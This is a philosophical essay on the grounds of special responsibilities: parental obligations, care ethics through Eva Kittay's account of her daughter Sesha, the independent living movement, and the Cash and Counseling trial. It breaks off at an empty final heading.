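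Millum (2008), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?*, gives a more realistic case. Gaston and Loretta, casual acquaintances, have sex while he is using a condom and she is on the pill, but she becomes pregnant. Gaston offers to pay for an abortion and tells her that he won't support a child. She decides to have the child and sues him for support. On the usual view, he owes as much as a man who took no precautions. This looks unfair, as does the fact that only Loretta could avoid parenthood after conception. But making child support proportional to the risk a man took wouldn't help, because other men who slept with Loretta also took a risk and would have to contribute even though they aren't the father.

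David Archard defends a causal account of parental duties on which men like Gaston owe less. He distinguishes the obligation to ensure that someone acts as a parent to the child from the responsibilities of acting as one. Causing a child to exist creates only the obligation, which people can satisfy by finding good adoptive parents.

Brake denies that causation creates even this much. She argues that because obligations limit our liberty, only our own choices or wrongdoing can create them. She admits that few people make a solemn decision to become parents, but she thinks someone who continues a pregnancy, buys baby clothes and takes the infant home has tacitly accepted the role. The only other way to describe taking a baby home, she says, is "baby-snatching". A kidnapper can't become a parent by setting up a nursery, though, because her theory also requires that the child be his to raise.

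The obvious objection to Brake's view concerns fathers who disappear. She can easily condemn those who accepted the role and then abandoned it. She says that men who never accepted it share everyone's general duty to rescue a child in danger, that the law may make them pay to protect mothers and children from poverty, and that a man who took no precautions has harmed the woman he made pregnant. Porter replies that this puts the blame in the wrong place, because we think the father has failed his child, and not only the mother. If his only duty were to rescue, the nurses on the maternity ward would be better placed to do it, and if the only aim were to prevent poverty, the state could tax all adult men. This seems a good reply, though Porter concedes that it begs the question unless someone can say why fathering a child creates a special obligation to it.

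Brake also argued from abortion that if a woman doesn't acquire parental obligations merely by having sex when she could foresee a child, neither does a man. *Breaking the Bond* (2011) tries to rebut this inference. Thomson's case gives the inference limited support at best, because her main point was about nine months' use of someone's body, whereas a man who refuses to pay child support is keeping part of his salary.

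Causal theorists have their own problem, which philosophers call "too many parents". A landlord who rents a flat to a couple may contribute to their having a child, and so may the friend who introduced them. Nelson tries to exclude such people by counting only acts that are close to conception and jointly sufficient for it. Baron points out that a couple who conceive by IVF then fail the test, since conception would not have happened without the clinic. Porter accepts that an IVF technician must ensure that the resulting child receives care. Most people would find it hard to believe that a technician who did her job properly has this further responsibility.

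A deeper objection is that the neighbour existed before the motorcycle hit her. Harry Silverstein, whose argument Millum adopts, distinguishes causing someone to need help from causing a person to exist who needs help. Suppose a doctor can save a patient's life only with a drug that will later make him ill. According to Silverstein, if she gives it to him, having caused his later existence doesn't oblige her to treat the illness. She would be obliged to treat it if she had chosen that drug over a harmless one that would also have saved him. Parents resemble the doctor who had only one drug, since nobody can create a child without needs.

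Jeff McMahan agrees about the two doctors but gives a different reason. The first left her patient better off than he would otherwise have been, and the second left hers worse off than he would have been if she had acted as she should. On this view, creating a child gives its mother a duty to help it only if its existence would be bad for it without that help. McMahan denies that it would be, but his denial is much easier to accept in the case of an early abortion than in that of a newborn left to starve. The analogy with the first doctor also seems weak. She saved an existing person from death, whereas a child does not exist before it is conceived, so it is strange to treat conception as a favour that leaves the parents owing nothing.

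Millum adds that someone who injures your foot must pay your medical bills even if you can afford them. If parents owed support because they had caused their children's needs, a prosperous adult could apparently still require her parents to pay for her groceries. A causal theorist could answer that parents owe the care a person needs to become independent, which most people eventually do. But compensation may require too little of parents. Brake argues that it would cover only survival and a minimally decent life, and parents owe their children much more.

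Millum's own solution is that sex works rather like a promise. "I promise" binds us because we share an understanding of what the words do, and people in the societies he has in mind share a similar understanding about sex and fatherhood. Gaston therefore took on the responsibilities when he slept with Loretta. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What grounds paternal obligations* (2013) challenges attempts to find consent here by pointing out that a man who agrees to use contraception is expressing unwillingness to become a father. Millum can reply that the convention fixes what the act means, whatever Gaston wanted. But consent of this kind has little to do with what Gaston agreed to, and it won't satisfy anyone who became a voluntarist to protect people from unchosen burdens.

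The objection about existence doesn't apply when someone makes an existing person dependent, for example when a company encourages people to rely on its product. The motorcycle is a much better analogy for these cases.

### Relationships worth valuing

In a 1997 article, Scheffler bases his own answer to the voluntarist on relationships that people have good reason to value. On his view, the daughter does owe her mother something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account based on the value of relationships can also explain why slaves owe their masters nothing.

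In the 1994 lecture he had examined a related view, that people can't have rewarding relationships unless they commit themselves to putting each other first, and that these commitments create the duties. He found that accepting this view concedes most of what the voluntarist wants. The view also doesn't explain why we are required to favour our friends, since the great value of friendship may explain only why we are permitted to. The later argument is meant to explain the requirement, because someone who saw no reason in a friendship to do anything for his friend wouldn't really value it.

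Even so, having a reason to do something doesn't make it a duty. A man has a reason to go to his friend's piano recital, but he may stay at home if he is tired. Other critics doubt that the relationship provides the reason at all. "She's my mother" is a good explanation for driving to the airport only because her plane is about to land and she would like a lift. Apart from facts about her and what she needs, the relationship gives no reason to drive anywhere. Those who say that a relationship merely strengthens ordinary reasons to help struggle to explain loyalty, since nobody has even a weak reason to be loyal to everyone.

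Scheffler's account does little to explain the cases of the violinist and the baby. You have no relationship with the violinist worth valuing, and the woman has none with the baby when she opens the door of the hut, so if she must feed him, it has to be for some other reason.

### Changing one thing at a time

The two cases differ in several respects, and varying them separately helps show which ones matter. The size of the burden clearly matters. In Thomson's one-hour version, you are still the victim of a kidnapping and the violinist still needs your kidneys, but now you ought to stay. We can also increase the burden of caring for the baby. Suppose the woman could ski down to the valley today, but the baby wouldn't survive the journey, and no one else can reach the hut for nine months. If she stays, she will lose her job and miss her father's last months. By Thomson's standard, she may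 leave. Leaving the baby is harder to accept than unplugging the violinist, but it is no longer obvious that she must stay.

Whether helping requires the use of your body matters less than one might expect. If there were no formula, and the woman could breastfeed the baby for a week, most people would think she should. The use of her body may matter more to what others can do to make her help. We might want the law to punish her for leaving the formula in the cupboard, but hardly anyone would want the police to hold her down and make her nurse the baby.

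Thomson accepts that you kill the violinist by unplugging yourself, whereas the woman would only let the baby die. Most people think killing is worse, so this difference ought to make leaving the baby easier to justify, and it can't explain why we judge that leaving the baby is wrong but unplugging yourself is permissible.

The lack of other helpers can't explain the difference either, because the violinist and the baby each have only one possible helper. It does determine who must act and for how long. If there were a second walker in the hut, the two could share the work, and when the path clears the woman can hand the baby over to the authorities and go home. Parents can't meet their responsibilities just by keeping a child alive until someone else turns up. Baron distinguishes parental obligations from the general duty of rescue in roughly this way.

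The person who could help did not cause the need in either case. If you had ruined the violinist's kidneys by serving him wine you knew might be contaminated, you would owe him far more than an hour's use of your kidneys, though perhaps not nine months in bed. Causing someone's dependence seems to increase how much you must sacrifice to help them, but you can have a duty to help even if you didn't cause it.

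These results are awkward for Goodin, whose principle already lacked a limit on how much a helper must give up. The violinist depends on you as completely as the baby depends on the woman, so dependence can't set that limit. Voluntarists can consistently say that the woman has only a natural duty of rescue, like the passer-by at the river. But a week of night feeds is a substantial burden, and she never agreed to it. If natural duties can impose such a burden without her agreement, it's unclear why special responsibilities never could. Voluntarists have a stronger case about longer commitments, since it would be surprising if sheltering from a storm could make someone responsible for raising a child for eighteen years.

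But suppose the snow lasts all winter and she looks after him until spring. When the rescuers arrive, she would probably owe him more than she did on the first night, at least enough that she should find out where they are taking him. A voluntarist can say that her months of small acts committed her to him, Goodin can say that the boy has come to depend on her in particular, and Scheffler can say that they now have a relationship worth valuing.

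## Eva Kittay and her daughter: what care ethics adds

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay reasons from a case in which the need for care never ends. The woman in the mountain hut, by contrast, can expect rescuers in the spring, and the boy she feeds will one day feed himself. Kittay's daughter Sesha has profound intellectual disabilities, cerebral palsy and seizures. Kittay (2001), in *When Caring Is Just and Justice Is Caring*, explains that Sesha, then thirty, can't feed or dress herself, walk or talk. Kittay would rather have started with what Sesha can do, such as give hugs and kisses and enjoy water and music. When people ask how old her daughter is, she hesitates between Sesha's actual age and the age that reflects how she functions.

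For much of Sesha's life, her parents shared the work with a paid carer named Peggy. Kittay's chapter about Sesha in *Love's Labor* (1999) takes its title from something Peggy said after an exhausting attempt to make Sesha practise walking: "Not my way, Sesha. Your way. Slowly." A theory of special responsibilities should cover what Kittay and Peggy owe Sesha. Kittay thinks it should also cover what other people owe Peggy, which philosophers had mostly ignored.

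### From Gilligan to Tronto

Kittay is a proponent of care ethics, a family of moral theories that start from caring relationships and human dependence instead of agreements between equals. It grew out of *In a Different Voice* (1982) by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who distrusted the leading scale of moral development. Lawrence Kohlberg had based the scale on boys and men, and women tended to score lower on it. One of his questions was whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. An eleven-year-old called Amy said no. She worried about who would look after the wife if her husband went to prison, and thought he should talk to the pharmacist. Her answer earned little credit on Kohlberg's scale because she hadn't applied a principle. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning well about how to meet people's needs without damaging their relationships. Critics have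 questioned Gilligan's methods, but Amy's way of thinking could be good even if boys use it just as often.

Nel Noddings traced the duty to care to a natural impulse, such as the one most people feel when a baby cries. When the impulse is missing, she thought, we can draw on our memories of caring and being cared for. Van der Weele (2021) warns in *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* that many people who need care don't prompt this impulse in others. A bad-tempered old man with dementia may need as much help as a baby and get far less sympathy.

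Virginia Held thinks that if a woman ought to honour her father, the reason is what this particular father did over the years, which no general rule about fathers can capture. Goodin would instead explain the woman's duty by a principle that also covers clients and strangers.

Joan Tronto treated care as a political matter and divided it into four phases. Someone notices a need (caring about), someone accepts responsibility for meeting it (taking care of), and someone does the actual work (care-giving). In the fourth phase, care-receiving, the response of the person cared for shows whether the care has worked. Tronto later added "caring with", in which citizens share this work fairly. She observed that powerful people tend to do the noticing and arranging and leave the hands-on work to others. A father who hires a good nurse for his son, for example, may sincerely believe that he is looking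 after him, even though the nurse does all the hands-on work.

For Kittay, care combines the work with an attitude of concern for the other person, since someone who doesn't respond to Sesha is unlikely to find out what she needs. Kittay (2016), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*, adds that care in the full sense is a "success term": if Peggy tries her best and Sesha doesn't flourish, Peggy hasn't fully cared for her. Kittay doesn't blame Peggy for this, because she thinks our obligation is to try as best we can.

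### Those whom the social contract leaves out

Kittay calls someone in Sesha's position a charge, and the person who looks after her a dependency worker, whether or not anyone pays for the work. A provider, such as a husband, an employer or the state, supplies the money and other resources they both need. Peggy was a dependency worker, while Kittay was sometimes one too and sometimes one of the providers who paid Peggy.

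Philosophers in the social contract tradition ask what rules free and equal people would agree to live by. John Rawls, the most influential of them in the twentieth century, imagined citizens who cooperate fully throughout their lives. They can pursue their own idea of a good life and recognise that others may fairly do the same. Kittay's daughter, Sesha, can't take part in such an agreement, and she will never repay the cost of her care in work or taxes. A contract theorist can easily say that looking after her would be kind, but Kittay wants to know why failing to do so would be unjust.

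Her more original point concerns Peggy, who was able to negotiate. Contract theorists usually assume that each party speaks up for his own interests, but a good carer spends much of her time attending to someone else's. She also has less time to earn money or go to meetings. A man without such duties may be free to negotiate only because his wife is at home with the children. If all the negotiators are like him, they may well forget to discuss who does the caring.

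Rawls could reply that a theory should begin with the simple case and deal with disability later, and Kittay acknowledges that he doesn't seem to deny that people like Sesha are citizens. Postponing disability would be reasonable if dependence were unusual, but everyone begins life as a baby and most people eventually become ill or frail. Kittay (2020), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, describes people without disabilities as only "temporarily abled". Rawls's citizens might therefore agree to look after one another in old age. It is harder to see why they would provide for Sesha, since they already know that they can cooperate.

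### An enslaved carer and his master

Kittay agrees with Goodin that we can have duties to people who depend on us even if we never accepted those duties. Parents may choose to have a child without considering that it might have special needs, but Kittay thinks they are still responsible for its well-being. A voluntarist could reply that they accepted this risk when they decided to have a child, but it would be odd if their duty to a disabled child depended on what they had thought about beforehand.

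Goodin holds that it doesn't matter how the dependence came about. Kittay rejects this, using a case from Margaret Walker's novel *Jubilee*. Jim, an enslaved house servant, has gone to war with the heir to a plantation, who is mortally wounded. Jim decides to carry the dying man home and then leave. On Goodin's principle, Jim appears to have a duty to look after his master even if this means losing his chance to escape, a conclusion Kittay finds "bizarre".

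Goodin answers that Jim is also vulnerable to his own choices, so he may put his own freedom first. Kittay replies that parents often have to put a helpless child's needs before their own. If Jim needn't do the same for an equally helpless master, she argues, the reason must be that the relationship is coercive and unjust, and this injustice cancels the duty. The philosopher Lisa Tessman objects that the dying man still needs help. Kittay agrees that perhaps someone should help him, but says his need doesn't show that it should be Jim. She thinks Jim took him home because of the attachment he had formed while looking after the family.

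This revision deals well with the sick kidnapper who demands care from his captive. The violinist is harder, because he didn't kidnap anyone. Kittay sometimes limits the exception to cases in which the dependent person is part of the unjust arrangement, but elsewhere she suggests that the duty lapses whenever the helper was coerced into the role. On the broader version, you could unplug the violinist even if he needed you for only an hour, which seems wrong. The narrower version is better, but it can't settle Kittay's own case of a woman forced to give birth after a rape. Kittay says that the child has a right to care but is reluctant to say that the mother must raise it. The child has done nothing unjust, so if the mother may refuse, it must be because raising the child is too much to ask of her.

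### What others owe to carers

Someone who spends all day feeding, washing and lifting another person can't spend it earning a living, so she depends on someone else to provide for her. Kittay calls the carer's dependence derivative because it results from her charge's dependence. The carer's need for support grows with the amount of care her charge needs.

Kittay (1997), in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care*, applied this to Aid to Families with Dependent Children, an American benefit that Congress had just abolished. Ninety per cent of the adults who received it were women. Many politicians regarded their dependence on welfare as a defect of character and wanted them to find jobs. Kittay answered that they depended on welfare because their children depended on them, and that caring for those children was already work.

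Carers are also easy to exploit. Families usually don't pay their own members for this work, and employers often hire women who have few other options. A carer can't easily go on strike, because her charge would be the first to suffer. But carers also have power over their charges. If a carer mistreated Sesha, Sesha couldn't tell anyone. Kittay doubts that supervision alone can prevent abuse, and relies more on the affection that often grows between a carer and her charge. She therefore wants public money to fund training for carers and the same benefits that other workers have, for Sesha's sake as well as the carer's.

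Kittay calls the principle behind this doulia, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Whoever cares for people who can't look after themselves has a claim to support from others. This differs from ordinary reciprocity, in which the person who benefits returns the favour. The baby can't do that, so somebody else must help the mother. In the general form that Collins quotes in *Care Ethics*, Kittay's principle is that people should receive care according to their need and give it according to their capacity, with social institutions supporting those who give it.

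Kittay argues that we owe carers this support, as a duty and not just a kindness, because everyone is "some mother's child". Each of us survived because somebody thought we were worth looking after, and if Sesha is worth looking after, so is Peggy. This shows that Peggy's needs count as much as Sesha's, but not that taxpayers, rather than the family that employs her, have to meet them. Kittay can make a better argument for public support by adding that the rest of us benefit from care work, because if carers stopped, we would have to take over or let people die.

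It leaves a problem about migrant carers. The second edition of *Love's Labor* discusses women who leave their own families to care for children in richer countries. Even if a family paid such a woman well and gave her long holidays, her own children would still be growing up without her.

### Stating the duty as a principle

Daniel Engster, another care ethicist, points out that Goodin and Kittay say we must protect people who are vulnerable to us but don't explain why their vulnerability should matter to us. Chadha-Sridhar (2026), in *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?*, sets out Engster's attempt to explain this. We all value our own survival and well-being, and we claim care from other people when we need it. In doing so, we imply that people who can care for those in need ought to do it. It would then be inconsistent to refuse when someone else needs care from us.

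Chadha-Sridhar objects that a man could say, without contradicting himself, that he demands nothing from anybody and will pay for whatever care he needs. He cried for milk as a baby, but a crying baby isn't making a claim about what people ought to do. She thinks Engster would do better to appeal to fairness: people who benefit from the practice of caring should do their share to keep it going. But fairness arguments normally apply only to benefits that people have accepted voluntarily, which excludes care in infancy. Such arguments also suggest that those who have received the most care owe the most, so Sesha would owe more than almost anyone, while a man who has been healthy since childhood would owe rather little.

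Engster's original argument still has some force against people who expect care and would resent not getting it, which is nearly everybody. It doesn't tell them whom to care for, though. Stephanie Collins tries to answer that question with what she calls the dependency principle. Many care ethicists distrust principles, but Collins points out that nurses with too many patients can't divide their time by sympathy alone. As Collins (2015), in *The Core of Care Ethics*, formulates it, someone has a responsibility when three conditions hold:

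- another person has an important interest that is unfulfilled;
- the agent is sufficiently capable of fulfilling it;
- the agent's most effective way of fulfilling it would not be too costly.

The responsibility is weightier if the agent could also do this with less sacrifice than anyone else. In her earlier thesis, *The scope of dependence-based duties*, Collins had held that an agent has a duty only if nobody else could help with less sacrifice. That condition would have allowed a bystander to walk away from a drowning child because the man next to him had older shoes and so would lose less by wading in.

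Sesha easily satisfies the condition about interests. She needs food several times a day, and she has an interest in company and music. Kittay and Peggy meet the condition about capability, because both can look after her better than a stranger who doesn't know what her gestures mean.

Whether the burden on a carer is acceptable depends on how other people treat her. Chadha-Sridhar imagines a carer whose employers run out of money, and thinks she needn't go on looking after their chronically ill daughter without pay. If Kittay had stopped paying Peggy, Peggy's responsibility would presumably have ended too, at least once someone else could take over. People who fail to support carers may therefore also leave the person who needs care with no one who has a duty to look after her.

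The lowest-cost condition is the most awkward. A billionaire could hire excellent nurses for Sesha and hardly notice the expense, so his responsibility to her seems weightier than her parents'. Collins could reply that Sesha has an interest in being with people who know and love her, which he can't buy. This is a good reason for her parents to spend time with her, but it doesn't explain why they should pay the nurses and he shouldn't.

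Chadha-Sridhar tries to explain this by combining natural and special duties. In her view, everyone has a natural duty to meet other people's compelling needs when the burden is reasonable, but it stays dormant until a relationship of dependence triggers it. In the same way, a grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a reason to buy less only because you already had a reason to buy less if the price went up. The relationship can arise by accident, as when you come across a bleeding stranger, or through laws and customs, as with parents. The billionaire may have to contribute through his taxes, but no law or custom makes him responsible for Sesha's daily care. This is close to Goodin's view that convention picks out the parents, and it doesn't explain why parents so often seem to be the right people for the job.

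Collins also applies her principle to organisations that can make decisions and act on them, including states. This is important for Sesha, who moved into a residential home in her thirties and will probably outlive her parents. Her parents can't promise to be there in forty years, but an organisation can arrange for somebody to be. It can also share the work among enough people that nobody is overburdened. Collins adds a "Coordination Principle" for cases where no suitable organisation exists. It says that people who could meet a need together have duties to respond to one another so as to meet it, or to form a group that can. Goodin's bathers, who ought to appoint a lifeguard, are an example.

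Engster thinks the dependency principle demands too much. In his review of the book, he imagines that a neighbour's daughter knocks on his door and asks him to take her to church, because her mother is at work. He had planned only to watch sport on television, so he would give up little by taking her, and nobody else is better placed to do it. It would be nice of him to go, but he doubts he has a duty to. If he did, he might also have to help his other neighbours build model aeroplanes and prune their roses.

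He suggests a narrower definition of the interests that count. Counting only basic needs would solve the problem, but a carer who kept Sesha clean and fed but never played her music would be doing a poor job. Perhaps a neighbour owes Sesha help only with serious needs, while people already responsible for her also owe her some of the pleasures of an ordinary life. Collins's conditions alone don't make this distinction, because they don't mention existing relationships.

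### Exploitation, public standing and the choice of example

Feminist critics have argued that by praising care, care ethicists encourage women to stay in a subordinate role. Collins accepts that there is some truth in this, but replies that the duty to care applies to everyone, so the women who usually do the work are only "doing what we all already should be doing". That is correct, but it won't make men do their share. If a husband ignores his duty, the baby still needs feeding, and the work falls to his wife because she is nearby.

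Chadha-Sridhar goes further, imagining a society whose laws require women to care for men but not men for women. She argues that such an unfair system creates no moral duty to care at all. This seems right about the men, but it would be a worrying conclusion about babies, since many societies leave most childcare to women and the babies aren't to blame. The narrower version of Kittay's exception gives a better result. A husband who benefits from the unfair arrangement loses his claim to his wife's care, but their baby keeps its claim. The mother must still feed the baby, and the injustice gives her a claim against her husband and the state for help and compensation.

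Another criticism is that Kittay makes dependence too private. In Kittay's account, Sesha depends on her carer, and the carer depends on providers and on society. Laura Back (2014), in *Private Dependence, Public Personhood*, argues that such "nested obligations" produce a two-tier system of justice that leaves care relationships outside politics. On this view, the disabled person's fellow citizens hear about her only through her carer. Back would keep Kittay's demand for collective support but begin from the disabled person's own membership of the community.

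Kittay can fairly say that Sesha needs an advocate because she can't speak for herself. But Sesha can have more than one, and even devoted carers make mistakes. Van der Weele recounts a case from the disability researcher Jenny Morris, who visited a young man at the residential school where he had lived since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff all told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no. After he left, Morris visited him at a day centre and found him taking an active part in relationships with staff and other disabled people. The staff there had assumed that he had a right to communicate and looked for ways to help him do so. The case supports Back's view that we should consult many sources about what a dependent person wants. It also supports Kittay, since good care enabled him to take part.

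Finally, care ethicists and their critics may be thinking of different kinds of dependent people. Van der Weele finds that writers on dependency usually have one of four in mind. Those who think of an infant regard dependence as natural and temporary. Kittay thinks of someone like Sesha, whose dependence is permanent. Others think of a physically disabled person who could run her own life if institutions didn't prevent her, or a refugee whose survival depends on officials and strangers. Van der Weele suspects that theorists sometimes choose the example that suits their existing opinion of care.

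Their disagreements are still substantive, because they have to decide how to treat people whose situation resembles more than one of the examples. Kittay distinguishes inevitable dependence from dependence that other people impose. But someone who has learned about care from Sesha's life may be too quick to speak for others. A lawyer who uses a wheelchair may need help getting out of bed every morning, but she would rightly be furious if her helper answered questions for her.

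## The independent living movement: protection that keeps people dependent

A lawyer who needs help getting out of bed may want to keep her helper, as long as she gives the instructions. From the 1960s onward, disabled activists in the United States built a movement on the distinction between needing help and being controlled by the people who provide it. They argued that the institutions meant to protect them had made them more dependent than their impairments had.

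### From a hospital ward to a movement

In 1962 Ed Roberts, who was paralysed by polio, enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley. He slept in an iron lung, a large machine that helped him breathe, and no dormitory could take it. The director of the campus hospital offered him a room on an empty floor. In a recollection published by the disability magazine Mouth, Roberts says he insisted that he would be "independent and not a patient" and would hire his own attendants.

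*Becoming the Rolling Quads* (Danforth, 2018) describes what followed. John Hessler, who had broken his neck at sixteen and spent more than five years in a county hospital, moved in the next year, and others joined them later. They used public money to hire, train and supervise the attendants who washed and dressed them. By the end of the decade the attendants had also taken over routine medical tasks, such as catheter care, from the nurses. The hospital was still the only housing the university offered the students.

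In 1968 the state's Department of Rehabilitation turned the arrangement into a formal programme with strict rules. The students had to keep a B average in their main subject, take a minimum number of courses each term, and get a counsellor's approval for what they studied. Many of them needed hours each morning to wash, eat and dress, so the course minimum was hard to meet. In 1969 the department withdrew its support from two students and stopped funding Roberts's doctoral research, although all three were in good standing with the university. The counsellor had some grounds for this. She said the two students had missed a whole term of classes, and she thought other people could make better use of the money and places.

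Eleven of the fifteen residents organised against her as the Rolling Quads. They took their case to the newspapers, and the department replaced her. In 1972 members of the group helped to found the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, where disabled people ran services for other disabled people, and several hundred similar centres followed. *The Movement for Independent Living and Disability Rights* (Hahn, 1999) also traces the movement to students at the University of Illinois who refused to live in nursing homes or hospitals. The Berkeley students briefly considered a dormitory of their own, but Cathy Caulfield, the first woman on the ward, told the others that although she loved them, she would not live with them forever.

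The activists needed a new meaning for "independence", because most of them would always need a lot of help. The American National Council on Independent Living (NCIL) contrasts their view with that of rehabilitation professionals, who aimed at "maximum self-care". The professionals would consider the lawyer more independent if she learned to dress herself, even if it took her two hours and she missed her first meeting. For the activists, she is independent if she decides who dresses her, when and how. The historian Paul Longmore, quoted on a State of Minnesota website, said that disabled people prize "not self-sufficiency but self-determination".

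This definition fits well with Kittay's view in *Dependency*. Many people feel contempt for dependence, but she thinks we might as well complain about our dependence on air. The activists could agree, since they objected to other people controlling their help, not to the help itself. But the definition fits people like Roberts, who could tell an attendant exactly what to do, better than people like Kittay's daughter Sesha, who can't.

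### How protection produces the need for more of it

In its comparison, NCIL also attributes part of the problem to medical, rehabilitation and charity services themselves, which it calls "dependency-creating". For example, a man of twenty might break his neck and move into a nursing home. The staff choose his meals, manage his money and decide when he goes to bed, at first because he is ill and later because that is how the home works. He gives up his flat, and his friends visit less and less. When he asks to leave ten years later, an assessor notes that he has nowhere to go and has never hired a helper, paid a bill or directed someone in cooking a meal for him, and she reasonably concludes that he needs to stay.

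He needs the home more than he did, though his injury is no worse, because he has had no practice at making decisions and his alternatives have disappeared. The home caused much of this. The assessor is treating an effect of the protection as a reason for it. This can happen without malice, and the staff may be very fond of him.

The Berkeley ward is better evidence that institutions deprive people of alternatives than that they deprive them of skills. After five years in a county hospital, Hessler helped organise a campaign and later directed the university's programme for disabled students. Institutions therefore don't always destroy people's ability to run their lives, though the students who reached Berkeley were hardly typical of people in institutions. The hospital's doctors had seen few people with such severe paralysis outside nursing homes, and considered "independent living" and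 "major disability" incompatible. Because nobody had given such people the chance to live elsewhere, the doctors had little reason to doubt this. Similarly, the staff who looked after the young man Jenny Morris met had little chance of finding out that they were wrong to think he couldn't indicate yes or no.

This is a form of pathogenic vulnerability, the kind produced by an arrangement that was supposed to help. The students' need for public money wasn't itself pathogenic, because they would have needed somebody to pay for their attendants in any case. The pathogenic part arose because the state tied that money to their housing and their courses. A student who displeased one counsellor could lose his attendants, his room and his degree together, whereas other students could miss a term of classes without risking their basic daily care. Goodin's duty to remove exploitable dependence would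 already require the state to separate attendant funding from housing and courses. The activists' complaint goes further, since it would apply even if the counsellor never threatened anyone.

### The duty to foster independence

Rogers and colleagues think that Goodin's principle invites this sort of mistake because it requires us to protect people but gives too little guidance on helping them act for themselves. Goodin could answer that protecting people's interests includes protecting their interest in running their own lives. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that he allows for this, but object that he doesn't explain what to do when a person's control over her life conflicts with her safety.

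Their own view, which Catriona Mackenzie has developed most fully, relies on a relational account of autonomy. On this account, people learn to make their own decisions with help from others, and they go on needing that help. A woman can't decide where to live if nobody tells her what flats are available, and she may not trust her own judgement if everyone around her ignores it. Autonomy therefore depends on some kinds of help, which is why Mackenzie and her colleagues want protection to promote people's autonomy "whenever possible". That is sensible, but it leaves hard cases open, such as whether a daughter should let her unsteady father go on using the stairs.

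Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) gives a fuller account of how someone passes from dependence to independence. He describes an independent reasoner as someone who can stand back from her desires and ask whether they are worth satisfying, and who can imagine several realistic futures and choose between them. Nobody is born able to do this. A small child acts to please the adults who look after her, and they have to teach her that she will please them by aiming at what is good rather than at pleasing them. This is hard for a parent who enjoys being obeyed or needed. Even as an adult, she will rely on friends to notice when she is deceiving herself.

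MacIntyre thinks we owe a debt to the people who looked after us before we could offer anything in return. We repay it mainly by looking after whoever needs care now, even though they may never repay us. The people who looked after us also taught us to think for ourselves, so we owe others that teaching too. A protector who keeps someone safe but never lets her judge anything for herself therefore repays only part of the debt.

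MacIntyre wants people to become good at reasoning, and a teacher with that aim may want to delay handing over control until the pupil is ready. But the Rolling Quads wanted control immediately, including the freedom other students had to choose an unpromising subject or waste a term. The activists seem right about adults. We don't normally make people prove they are wise before we let them run their own lives, and the man in the nursing home can't become good at running his until someone lets him try.

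Some people cannot become independent. Rogers and colleagues accept that an incapacitating illness may make it impossible to remedy a person's powerlessness. Even then, carers can usually foster some autonomy. Sesha will never manage a budget, but she can show which music she likes, and Peggy learned to let her walk in her own way. For larger decisions, MacIntyre suggests that a severely disabled person needs someone to speak for her, as a friend who knows her well enough to say what she would say. The duty is then to find out what she wants and act on it.

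It is harder to know what to do when someone could be more independent but doesn't want to be. A widower of eighty may be glad that an agency sends a carer at nine and asks him nothing. By the activists' definition he can choose this, because leaving the arrangements to someone else is still his decision. But if the man in the nursing home says after ten years that he is happy to stay, he may be unable to picture anything else. Overruling him can't settle this, because it would take another decision away from him. The duty seems to require making him a real offer, such as a month in a flat with attendants and a guaranteed room to come back to, and then respecting his answer.

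### Cash and Counseling: a trial of handing over control

Critics of the movement worried that people who were old, frail or confused would be unsafe if they directed their own care. The US states of Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida tested this in a randomised trial called Cash and Counseling, which Brown, Carlson and colleagues evaluated in *Cash & Counseling* (2007). Between 1998 and 2002, the states enrolled about 6,600 volunteers, including 1,002 children in Florida. All were eligible for help at home from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

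The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a group that could receive a monthly allowance instead of agency care. At enrolment, the median allowance for adults ranged from $313 in Arkansas to $1,097 in New Jersey. People could spend the money on equipment or on workers of their choice, including most relatives. They had to write a spending plan, with a counsellor's help if they wanted it, and could name a friend or relative to manage everything for them. The other half could use agencies as before.

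Nine months later the researchers interviewed both groups by telephone. Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, report these results for adults:

| State and age group | Very satisfied with paid help: offered allowance | Very satisfied with paid help: agency care | Very satisfied with life: offered allowance | Very satisfied with life: agency care |
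|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, younger | 96% | 76% | 43% | 23% |
| Arkansas, elderly | 85% | 76% | 56% | 37% |
| New Jersey, younger | 83% | 70% | 38% | 21% |
| New Jersey, elderly | 80% | 60% | 47% | 25% |
| Florida, younger | 92% | 65% | 64% | 50% |
| Florida, elderly | 74% | 69% | 36% | 28% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in elderly Floridians' satisfaction with paid help. The groups offered an allowance were also much more likely to have their needs met. But Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues (2019), in *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs*, found that significant unmet needs remained. Their 76 detailed case studies of participants showed problems with health and surroundings, and family carers who needed a break.

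The results on safety are perhaps the most important, since critics had predicted harm. Brown and colleagues compared the groups on eleven health problems that poor care can cause, in seven combinations of state and age. The people offered an allowance did not do worse in any of the 77 comparisons, and did significantly better in about a third. For example, 17.5% of elderly people in New Jersey who were offered it had new or worsening contractures, in which a joint stiffens and won't straighten, compared with 27.1% of those with agency care. Counsellors reported very few cases of abuse or fraud. But the states also checked workers' time sheets against the spending plans, and counsellors phoned and visited. The trial is therefore good evidence for control with some supervision, but provides little evidence about handing over the cash without it.

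It is less clear that control itself made people happier. In Arkansas, agencies were so short of workers that only 68% of younger adults in the comparison group were getting any paid care, against 95% of those offered the allowance. Some of the benefit must have come from having a paid carer at all. But people offered the allowance didn't receive more hours of care in total, because their relatives did less unpaid work. They also still did better when the researchers adjusted for how much of the planned care each group received. This suggests that choosing the carer mattered too.

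There are other reasons for caution. Only 6 to 10% of eligible adults enrolled, and they presumably liked the idea more than most. The researchers note that people assigned to agency care were often "terribly disappointed", which may have lowered their ratings. Relatives or other representatives answered about half of the follow-up interviews in New Jersey and three-quarters of those in Florida, and their views may have differed from the participants'. No one measured whether participants became better at making decisions. The trial shows that many people whom others thought too frail to direct their care could do so safely, often with a representative, but not how much their earlier protection had held them back.

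### When independence becomes an excuse

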